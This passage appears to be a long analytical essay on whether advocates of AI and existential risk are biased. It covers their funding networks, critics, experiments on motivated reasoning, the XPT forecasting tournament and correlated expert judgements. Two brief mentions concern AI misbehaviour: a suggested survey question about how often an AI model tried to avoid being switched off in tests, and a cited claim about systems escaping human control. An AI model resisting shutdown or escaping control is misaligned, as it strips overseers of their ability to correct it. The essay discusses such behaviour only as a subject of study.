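The people who warn of catastrophe share a small number of institutions. Existential-risk research developed around a few institutes, notably the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. AI safety has more organisations, but they depend heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

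For comparison, EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary summary with rough figures, estimates that total philanthropic funding for AI safety was $110–130 million in 2024 and that about 1,100 people worked in the field full-time in 2025. If the two sets of figures cover similar work, one organisation provides a very large share of the money.

The same funders and their associates pay for training programmes such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), where applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. Researchers often publish on LessWrong, a rationalist web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, newcomers must earn the trust of existing members, even if they already work professionally on AI alignment. Such rules select people and also influence them, because a newcomer who hopes to join has reason to write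 what current members will admire.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They open with an imaginary computer science student who is curious about ethics, joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, debates on the forums and takes a job at an AI company. The student chose to join the group, which then shaped much of what they did next.

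This research identifies ways influence could spread. It doesn't measure what people believed before they arrived, so it can't show how far their estimates moved. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the research to warn about monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

Members defend their insularity on practical grounds. For years most academics dismissed the subject as fringe, so there were few outsiders to work with. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Others say that peer review is too slow for AI. These reasons explain the insularity but do not make it harmless. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on deceptive AI with the flawed ape-language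 studies of fifty years ago, and complain that a small, overlapping set of authors makes most of the alarming claims.

There is also evidence that people in the field don't all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists, found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Concern extends well beyond the safety community. Most respondents to Field's survey weren't safety researchers, and 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

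AI research has other closed circles too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers with more than one paper. About 83% of the links stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field concerned with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Excluding people with only one paper removes many newcomers and occasional contributors, so the map may exaggerate the separation.

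### Community ties in the forecasting tournament

Some participants in the XPT had ties to these networks. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended an effective-altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The difference between the groups' estimates is therefore partly a difference between people with and without ties to a community that takes these risks seriously.

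Attending a single meetup is weak evidence of influence, though. Someone may have gone because they were already worried, or gone once and disliked it. Comparing experts who had attended with experts in the same subject who hadn't would be more useful, but even that wouldn't show whether the worry or the attendance came first.

The tournament's nuclear estimates count against simple copying. The same reader had expected people close to effective altruism to give a low estimate for nuclear war, because Ord's *The Precipice* put the existential risk from it at only about 0.1% over a century. The nuclear specialists put the risk of extinction alone more than five times as high. But they may have had fewer ties to the movement than the other experts, in which case they would have been less likely to copy Ord's estimate anyway.

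### The critics' accounts

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had been familiar with effective altruism since 2015, described in 2020 how a group could become uniform without anyone acting in bad faith. Members like working with people who share their values because it is quicker. Leaders who already resemble each other decide whom to hire and fund. Newcomers defer to leaders whom everyone considers brilliant, and anyone who questions a basic assumption risks seeming slow to understand. People who feel out of place then leave, which makes the group even more uniform.

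Her evidence was mostly her own experience, supported by surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. She accepted that the effective altruists might be right, but thought selection, shared reading or groupthink could also explain the gap. A movement devoted to doing the most good will appeal to consequentialists, so selection probably explains much of the gap. The figures don't measure estimates of risk.

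Readers who knew the movement agreed with parts of this. One pointed out that people in machine learning and philosophy also treat their pioneers with awe. Another thought that people on the edge of the movement deferred most, while those doing the research considered more alternatives. Cremer answered that such habits were normal, but that they were dangerous in a group hoping to act on behalf of all humanity.

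Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argued that existential-risk studies is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism. Few people hold these values, so Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be. Their evidence came from a close reading of the field's main texts. Cremer also said that colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding. This is direct testimony of pressure to conform, but outsiders can't easily judge how common such pressure is.

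People can take existential risk seriously without holding the techno-utopian values. Cremer and Kemp, who both worked on the subject and thought it vital, are examples, as is the Anthropic researcher who doubts longtermism.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly that seven movements form a single bundle of ideologies with roots in eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace people, money and ideas from one movement to the next. For example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist.

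James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to earlier versions of this argument in 2023. They said that it works like a conspiracy theory and ignores how much these movements disagree, since transhumanists include both socialists and libertarians. Shared ancestry can help explain why people know the same books. But the bundle also includes technologists who mock the warnings and want to build powerful AI as fast as possible, so a shared ideology can't by itself explain why only some of the people who hold it are afraid.

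These critics are also connected to one another. The journal First Monday published Gebru and Torres's paper and Ahmed and colleagues' study in the same special issue. The issue's editors, whom the journalist Justin Hendrix interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, believe that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say. These connections don't make the criticisms wrong, but a reader shouldn't treat them as independent of each other.

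### Older theories of why groups share fears

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that nobody can worry about everything, so groups choose dangers that suit their way of life. A voluntary group of equals, which can't force anyone to stay, benefits from believing that the outside world is corrupt and threatening. It favours hidden, irreversible dangers that it can blame on big business or the state, such as industrial pollution. People in markets and hierarchies fear whatever disrupts trade or order.

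If this theory is right, the dangers a group fears should have a common culprit, even if they have no common physical cause. AI and engineered viruses fit, since companies and laboratories could be blamed for both, but asteroids don't. A group that distrusts industry should also rank climate change near the top, yet highly engaged effective altruists give it low priority. Someone could defend the theory by describing them as technocrats who prefer problems that only clever people can solve, but a theory that can be adjusted to fit any list of fears doesn't explain why a group has the fears it does.

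Kahan made the idea easier to test. His theory of cultural cognition holds that people accept or reject claims about danger in ways that protect their standing in groups with shared values. Kahan places people on two scales, one for whether they prefer hierarchy or equality and one for whether they put the individual or the community first.

For a study in *Nature Climate Change* (2012), Kahan and colleagues measured the values of 1,540 American adults, tested their scientific literacy and skill with numbers, and asked them to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. People who favoured equality and community averaged about 7.4, while those who favoured hierarchy and individualism averaged about 3.2. The gap was wider among people with better test scores, though it should have been narrower if ignorance caused the disagreement.

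Knowledgeable people may be better at defending what their group believes. They may also know more of its arguments, which would widen the gap between groups even if nobody wanted a particular answer. Other researchers have found a much weaker link between values and fears. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reported that scales measuring these values typically explain only 5 to 10% of the variation in how people perceive risks.

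Cultural cognition predicts that fears will follow political and cultural lines, so someone who fears AI should tend to share the rest of their side's fears. The 2019 survey of effective altruists partly supports this. Rethink Priorities found that respondents who weren't on the left or centre-left were 2.8 times less likely to prioritise climate change. For AI, however, the strongest predictors were membership of LessWrong and having joined effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. Fear of AI seems more closely tied to membership of a small community than to American politics, at least among people already in or near that community.

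In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas described a more flattering possibility, the epistemic community. This is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas had studied the scientists who helped Mediterranean governments agree to control pollution. Such experts will fear several dangers together when they think the dangers have the same causes, but his account doesn't explain why they would agree about an unrelated subject such as ants.

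Haas also offered a way to tell these experts from an interest group. If evidence undermined the experts' causal beliefs, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would look for another argument for the same policy. Ahmed and colleagues call the AI safety world an epistemic community because it has shared values and methods, but an interest group could have those too. A critic can apply Haas's test by finding a causal claim that the advocates have given up and checking whether they also gave up the policies that depended on it.

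### Temperament

People may also join the same community because they have similar personalities. There is good experimental evidence that mood affects estimates of several dangers at once. Johnson and Tversky (1983) had people read a distressing newspaper story about a death and then estimate how often various causes kill people. Their estimates rose about as much for unrelated causes as for causes resembling the death in the story. People who are anxious by temperament might give higher estimates all the time, though the experiment tested a passing mood and everyday risks.

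Applying this to catastrophic-risk advocates is still conjecture. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that 51% of the XPT's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Because few busy experts would spend months debating catastrophe with strangers, the reader suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to arguments about AI. The reader also guessed that the most worried forecasters would score higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. Several participants gave more ordinary reasons for continuing or losing interest, such as prize money, a sense of commitment, slow feedback and the effort of reading other people's notes.

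Of the two traits, openness should matter most for AI, which was then the least familiar danger, while anxiety should raise estimates for everything. In percentage points, experts and superforecasters did differ most on AI and least on nuclear war. As ratios, though, the gaps for extinction from AI and nuclear war were about equally large, which looks more like a general difference, although it didn't extend to natural causes.

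Surveys of effective altruists give the openness theory some indirect support. In 2024, Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. But rejecting deference isn't a personality trait, and people may start to do it after experts dismiss something they care about.

The evidence fits the anxiety theory less well. In most countries women score somewhat higher than men on neuroticism, so if anxiety drove people towards catastrophic risks, one might expect more women to prioritise them. In the 2019 survey, men leaned towards AI and other existential risks, and women towards poverty, mental health, animal welfare and climate change. This is weak evidence, because the men and women who join differ in many other ways. A much better check would be to give applicants for a fellowship a personality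 test before they meet any of its members.

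## Testing for motivated reasoning directly

Someone who wants to believe a conclusion and someone who has good reasons for it may give identical answers in a survey. Experimenters try to tell them apart by controlling the evidence that people see, but the most common kind of experiment doesn't distinguish them.

### Why the usual experiment falls short

In a typical test, people judge how good a study is. Everyone reads the same description of the methods, but the experimenters tell some readers that the study supported their political side and others that it didn't. People tend to rate the study more highly when they like its conclusion. Since the methods were identical, this looks like bias.

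But a reader with no preference about the answer could do the same. Suppose Priya is 90% sure that some danger is serious. She thinks that 80% of studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other 20% are flawed and reach it only half the time, by chance. If a study finds that the danger is serious, she should be 88% confident that the study is sound (0.72 / 0.82). If a study with the same methods finds that the danger is slight, she should be only 44% confident (0.08 / 0.18). She trusts the second study less because its finding is unlikely given what she already believes, just as an adult would distrust bathroom scales that showed 20 kilograms.

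Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that many of the standard experiments can't separate motivated reasoning from the influence of prior beliefs. Changing a study's conclusion changes both how much people like it and how well it fits what they already believe. Experiments that vary which party endorses a policy have a similar flaw, because trust in their own party's judgement could also explain people's responses.

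Even though Priya doubts the study, reading that the danger is slight should still lower her confidence from 90% to 50%. A reader who had dismissed the study because it was unwelcome might have stayed at 90%. Researchers should therefore measure what people believe afterwards and compare it with what an unbiased person would believe. *Analytic Thinking and Political Belief Updating* criticises earlier experiments because they tended to do neither.

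Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same ambiguity throughout research on climate opinion. People who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media, but they may have wanted either reassurance that they were right or the sources they thought most accurate. In another experiment, Republicans read messages in favour of government action on the climate, and three of the eight messages reduced their support for it. That reaction could be sensible if they thought the speaker was well informed but had opposite goals to their own. Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence either way, not that motivated reasoning is rare.

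A critic who notices that catastrophic-risk advocates find more faults in reassuring studies than in alarming ones faces the same problem as these researchers, because the advocates may be judging the studies by what they already believe.

### Whether clever people are more biased

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested whether people who are good with numbers use that skill to protect their politics. In 2013 they showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. Some participants saw results for a skin cream:

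| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. At a glance the cream still seems to work, because most of the people who used it improved. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. The rest saw the numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime going up or down instead of a rash getting worse or better.

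Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Among roughly the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the handgun ban. Skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most when they were good at maths. If this were generally true, the intelligence of people who warn about AI would be a reason to trust them less.

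In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. They published their plan in advance and confirmed with one of the original researchers that the sample was representative enough. This time, more numerate people outperformed less numerate people by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the less numerate half were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. That is the opposite of the original result, though the difference between the two halves could be due to chance.

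Across all five topics, people were still 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political side. The gap was about 8 points after adjusting for what people already believed about the topic. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than most, but a short survey can't capture everything someone believes about gun control, so some of the remaining gap may come from differences in belief between the parties that the survey missed.

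### A message that carries no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoids the problem by giving people a message that would teach an unbiased person nothing. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions, for example about crime under President Obama. For each question, they gave the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came at random from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and participants rated how likely it was that the source was truthful.

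Suppose the message is "higher". The truthful source sends it if the answer is higher, and the lying source sends it if the answer is lower. The participant considers each 50% likely, so the message is equally probable from either source and doesn't indicate which one sent it. The same is true of "lower". Someone who trusts one message more than the other must be responding to something besides the evidence.

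Participants thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages favouring the other party. Their trust in messages on neutral topics fell between these two levels. The partisan gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Participants even trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. Thaler found the same effect a year later in a new sample, with a preregistered plan.

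He describes the effect with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

log odds that the source is truthful = prior log odds + log likelihood ratio + effect of the wish.

In this experiment the likelihood ratio is 1, so its logarithm is zero and only the wish can change the answer. If trust was centered on 50%, a 9-point gap means 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones. The wish then had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.545 / 0.455, or about 1.2.

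A single push of this size would only raise an estimate of 10% to about 12%, but ten in the same direction would raise it to about 40%. A small bias could therefore matter a lot for someone who spends years reading about a danger, if it affected how they judged each new piece of evidence separately.

The design's main weakness is that it depends on people reporting their medians accurately. Suppose someone thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is higher than the median they reported. They should then be 54.5% confident in a message that says "higher" and 45.5% confident in one that says "lower", which would produce the whole 9-point gap without any bias. Thaler checked for this kind of misreporting and concluded that it was unlikely to explain his results.

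### Running the test on risk forecasters

Nobody appears to have tried this on people who forecast catastrophes, but it would be fairly easy. The questions would need answers that already exist but that the participants don't know, so researchers couldn't ask about human extinction by 2100. They could ask about the results of an unpublished trial, the number of accidents at high-security laboratories last year, or how often an AI model tried to avoid being switched off in a set of tests.

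Half the forecasters should be worried about AI and pandemics, and half should not. The researchers should also include neutral questions, such as the length of a river, and questions about frightening subjects that existential-risk communities rarely discuss, such as deaths from falls. The answers could then separate explanations that a survey can't:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
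| Worried forecasters trust alarming messages more, but only about AI and pandemics | They want to be right about these dangers |
| Worried forecasters trust alarming messages more about everything | They are anxious |
| Worried forecasters trust reassuring messages more | They want the world to be safe |
| Unworried forecasters trust reassuring messages about AI and pandemics more | They want to be right, or want to be safe |
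| Neither group trusts one kind of message more | They show no sign of motivated reasoning |

To check whether forecasters reported their medians honestly, the researchers could have each one bet, at even odds, on whether the answer was above or below their number. An honest forecaster wouldn't care which side they got.

A hundred forecasters would probably be enough to detect an effect of 9 percentage points easily. Thaler's estimate had a standard error of 0.6 points with about ten times as many people, so with 100 people answering the same number of questions each, it would be about 0.6 × √10 ≈ 1.9 points. For a comparison of 50 worried forecasters with 50 unworried ones, the standard error would be about 3.8 points, so a small difference between the groups could go unnoticed.

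Researchers should also test whether arguing in public causes the bias. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the fact that an unbiased person should reach the same final belief whatever order they receive information in. In their first experiment, people read about a proposed law and learned which party's politicians supported it, either before or after seeing the arguments. The order made no difference, so they found no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the arguments.

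In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people at random to argue for or against a law. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the law than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to argue for a conclusion they hadn't chosen seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

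People who give talks and write articles about AI risk, whether to warn of it or dismiss it, are in much the same position. A forecaster who never has to defend a view in public may be a better judge. But people often become public advocates because they have studied a subject, and the experiment doesn't show that the bias is large enough to outweigh what they know.

### When uneven scrutiny is reasonable

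People often look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that this can be rational even when it predictably pushes their opinions in one direction.

In his example, you have to decide whether a string of letters with a gap in it can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you know the answer is yes, but if you don't, you can't be sure, because you may have missed one. Suppose you start out 50% confident that there is a word, have a one in four chance of finding one, and would drop to 45% if you failed. Your average confidence after searching would be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45% ≈ 59%. So you can expect to become more confident that there is a word, even though looking for one was a sensible way to find out.

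Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow this, because if you can predict that you will become more confident, you should be more confident already. In the puzzle, you would have to drop to 33% after failing to find a word, which brings the average back to 50%. Dorst replies that the theory assumes you always know how to respond to the evidence, and that a reasonable person who fails to find a word may not know how much that failure means.

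An AI safety researcher who looks for flaws in a reassuring paper may know enough to find a mistake, which would be clear evidence that the paper is weak. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the paper is sound or she has missed something. Each search makes her more accurate on average, but if she mostly checks reassuring papers, she will gradually become more worried, while a sceptic who mostly checks alarming papers will become less worried.

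Uneven standards of evidence are weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than they seem, but that doesn't make the advocate's final opinion reliable. An advocate who knows that she has checked only the opposing side's papers should expect her opinion to have drifted towards her own side, and could ask a sceptic to check the papers that support it. Refusing such a check would be more suspicious than the uneven scrutiny.

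### What four months of argument changed

The most direct evidence about advocates comes from the XPT, where few people changed their minds in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, even the most active participants rarely did. Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

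Karger and colleagues suggest that people search for confirming evidence more freely when nobody can embarrass them with the result. This explanation fits all three findings, but each has other possible explanations.

Participants may have kept their forecasts because they heard little that was new. Moving from the superforecasters' final median of 0.38% for extinction from AI to the experts' 3% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8. Few arguments are that strong, especially if the listener has heard them before. Each side also had little reason to defer to the other. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post about forecasts of existential risk, cites a literature review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range.

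Failing to change one's mind is no more suspicious in experts than in superforecasters. In fact, the AI experts' median forecast halved, although part of the drop may be because different people answered at the end. The tournament also encouraged participants to persuade each other, which may have put them in the same frame of mind as the people Little and Nunnari told to argue for a side.

Long-range forecasts differ more than short-range ones partly because yearly risks add up. Suppose Ines puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.04% per year and Jack puts it at 0.005%. Over 8 years, their forecasts are about 0.32% and 0.04%, a gap of less than a third of a percentage point. Over 78 years, they are about 3.1% and 0.4%, a gap of 2.7 points. Ines looks much more extreme over the longer period, although her yearly estimate is still eight times Jack's. The contrast between the short and long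 forecasts would be even larger if she thought AI would become dangerous only after it surpassed human abilities, because she and Jack might then agree completely about the next few years.

Many people who worry about AI expect nothing unusual to happen until it is too late, so their forecasts don't show that they are avoiding feedback. But this theory is also convenient for someone who doesn't want to be proved wrong. Researchers could ask the same people long-range questions that have little to do with AI, such as what the world's population will be in 2100. If their answers to those were extreme too, the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts would be a good explanation. If they were extreme only about AI, the reason might be a particular theory about AI or a particular wish.

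Another way would be to ask forecasters which events in the next two years would make the long-run danger more likely, and then score their forecasts of those events. This isn't easy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), published before the tournament, described existential risk as a subject with slow feedback and few good short-run indicators of the long run.

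People may overestimate how worried others are because they assume that others think as they do. They may also know mostly worried people, as anyone who works in AI safety probably does. The best test would be to check whether the least worried participants underestimated other people's forecasts by a similar amount. If they did, the mistake would be a common human one rather than specific to people who fear AI.

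The tournament is therefore weak evidence of confirmation-seeking. If the three findings together had a probability of 0.8 under that explanation and 0.5 under the alternatives, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6, which would raise a 30% suspicion to about 41%. (These probabilities are guesses.) Even confirmation-seeking would not establish motivated reasoning, because people can look for confirming evidence out of habit, without wanting the conclusion to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses how prior beliefs are related to motivated reasoning, which researchers are still debating.

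### Signs an outside judge can look for

Few advocates will ever take part in Thaler's experiment, so outsiders mostly have to judge them by what they publish. One useful sign is whether they rank dangers far apart. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave these rough estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
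| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord considers AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war and 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids. Someone drawn to disaster in general would probably have rated a threat as dramatic as asteroids higher. But someone who wanted AI to be important would also rank it far above everything else, so the ranking is good evidence against general alarmism but not against a bias about AI. The Doomsday Clock can't be checked this way because it combines nuclear war, climate change and AI into a single time, so readers can't tell how much the *Bulletin* thinks each one matters.

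Advocates should also lower their estimates after good news. Ord did this when the evidence about climate change improved, but it was probably easy for him, since he never ranked climate change near the top of his list of risks. It would be more impressive if an advocate lowered their estimate for the danger they are known for.

A harder case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that good behaviour by today's AI systems reveals little about systems powerful enough to escape human control. They may be right, but if good behaviour isn't reassuring, bad behaviour by the same systems shouldn't be very alarming. Suppose someone puts a risk at 10% and expects a 20% chance of a bad test result, which would raise their estimate to 30%. A good result should then lower it to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Dorst would make an exception for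 ambiguous evidence, but that shouldn't apply to a test whose possible results are clear and agreed on beforehand.

Another good sign is publishing something that weakens one's own case. In 2019, Ord and two Oxford colleagues used how long humans have existed to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that the risk was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. This made part of their own field look less urgent, although a critic could point out that it also made human-caused dangers look more important by comparison. By contrast, Cremer says colleagues urged her and Kemp not to publish their criticism, partly for fear of losing funding.

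Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away.) His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about the dangers of AI. However, sincere people can still engage in motivated reasoning, and he may have valued his reputation or his friends' respect more than the money.

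Finally, advocates should be able to say what would change their minds. In a 2008 essay, Bostrom hoped that scientists would find no trace of life on Mars. If life had begun independently on two neighbouring planets, it would probably be common in the universe, and the absence of visible alien civilisations would suggest that something usually destroys them. He therefore specified which findings would make him more or less worried. The forecasters did something similar when they said how much a future laboratory trial would change their estimate of an outbreak, and their trial could happen much sooner.

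People who dismiss the risks should also say what would prove them wrong. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen complained that people who fear AI can't do this, but he didn't do it for his own claim that it is a category error to think AI might decide to kill humanity.

None of these signs is conclusive, and an advocate who knew about them could imitate some of them. An advocate can easily publish a table in which asteroids come last, but would find it much harder to name a result in advance and then publicly lower their estimate when the evidence goes against them.

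### Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial reason to think AI is safe, but the people he criticises also have reasons to think it isn't. Someone who works for an AI safety organisation and concludes that the danger is small may have to find a new job, disappoint a funder and disagree with most of their friends. They might also have to accept that ten years of work they thought was helping to save the world had been unimportant.

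Wanting to belong can also shape people's views, since someone whose opinion has no effect on the climate can still lose the trust of friends and colleagues over it. Kahan and colleagues think this pressure is rare, because few factual questions become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't divide into camps over whether antibiotics work, for instance. AI risk probably is such a symbol in some communities, including ones that expect members to be worried and ones that expect them to be excited about technology.

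The financial motives are probably stronger on the side of reassurance, since far more money goes into building AI than into warning about it. Company founders, investors and employees with shares stand to lose if governments decide their products are too dangerous to sell. Apart from money, people would rather not believe that they and their children might die in a catastrophe. Advocates presumably feel this too, which may counteract their wish to be proved right.

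A motive is better evidence of motivated reasoning if people's opinions change when the motive does. Simply having a motive is not enough, because almost everyone has one and many people have several that conflict. Researchers could compare what AI employees say about the risks before and after they sell their shares, or what safety researchers say before and after they leave the field for unrelated work. But people may leave because they have changed their minds, so it would help to study those who left for other reasons, such as a partner's job.

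Sometimes it isn't clear which view a motive would favor. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A supporter could say they were acting against their own interests, because their salaries and shares depend on rapid AI development. A critic could answer that slower development might protect companies that are already ahead. Andreessen made a similar accusation in 2023, when he compared some AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, arguing that regulation would shield them from competitors.

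A hypothetical employee with shares worth $2 million would lose $1 million if slower development halved their value. If it instead kept out competitors and raised their value by 20%, she would gain $400,000. She would have to think the second outcome at least 71% likely to expect to make money from a slowdown. An employee of a company that was falling behind might benefit more, because a slowdown could give the company time to catch up. Either employee might care more about what colleagues thought of her than about the shares.

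Information about who signed could help settle the argument. If employees who held many shares were less likely to sign than colleagues in similar jobs who held few, that would suggest signing went against their financial interests. If people at leading companies were especially likely to sign, and supported rules that would affect new competitors more than their own employers, the critic's explanation would be more plausible.

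## Discounting expert judgements that are not independent

People who have no wish to exaggerate a danger can still mislead a listener if they all learned about it from the same source. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a certain laboratory has created a dangerous virus, and that a worried report from an inspector would double the odds. If ten inspectors visit separately and each writes a worried report, the odds double ten times:

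(0.1 / 99.9) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.03, which is a probability of about 51%.

But if one inspector visits and the other nine repeat what she wrote, the odds double only once and the probability is 0.2%, even though the listener still hears ten warnings.

Experts rarely copy each other this completely. More often they have read the same books and talked to the same colleagues, but have also done some thinking of their own. The judgements of ten such experts should then count for more than one independent judgement but less than ten.

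### How many judges a group is worth

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as a given group of dependent ones. If n judges are equally accurate, and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived the effective number of judges by asking how many independent experts would leave a decision maker equally uncertain. If n judges' errors each have variance v and are unrelated, they partly cancel out when the answers are averaged, and the average's error has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the shared part doesn't cancel out, and the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have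 that same variance.

| Correlation between errors | 15 judges count as | 150 judges count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 150 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The XPT had 15 experts on existential risk in general. If their errors correlated at 0.6, they would count as about 1.6 independent judges, and recruiting 135 more like them would raise that only to about 1.7. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between errors, however many people join.

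Headcounts are therefore a poor guide. On extinction from AI, the XPT's 88 superforecasters outnumbered its 29 AI experts three to one. But if r were 0.6 within each group, each would count as only 1.6 to 1.7 independent judges, and the larger number of superforecasters would be almost no reason to prefer their answer.

### Correlated errors and correlated opinions

The formula requires the correlation between experts' errors. The correlation between their opinions is much easier to measure, but it can be high simply because the experts are all correct.

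*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes an earlier study in which 13 managers and sales staff forecast how many pages *Time* magazine sold in each year from 1965 to 1978. On average, two people's forecasts correlated at 0.60. If their errors had also correlated at 0.60, the 13 would have counted as about 1.6 independent judges. But some of the correlation probably arose because everyone gave higher forecasts for better years. Suppose each forecast was the true figure plus a personal error, the errors were uncorrelated, and the true figures had 1.5 times the variance of the errors. The forecasts would still correlate at 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6, but the 13 people would count as 13 independent judges.

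To find out which is closer to the truth, one has to compare many forecasts with what happened, and nobody can do that for human extinction. The spread of the experts' answers doesn't help much, because it reflects only the part of their errors that they don't share. If r is 0.6, the variance among their answers will typically be 40% of the variance of their errors, so they can agree closely and all be far from the truth.

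The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Calculating how strongly participants' errors on these questions correlated would partly test whether their judgements were independent. The result might not apply to extinction, though, because a mistaken belief about how resilient societies are could distort everyone's estimates for 2100 but hardly affect their forecasts for the next two years.

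### Why experts agree

In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert makes a judgement by weighting several cues, such as the results of medical tests, and adding them up, with some random error. The correlation between two experts' judgements depends on how many cues there are, how strongly the cues correlate, how unevenly each expert weights them, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how much random error the experts make. The correlation between the cues usually matters most.

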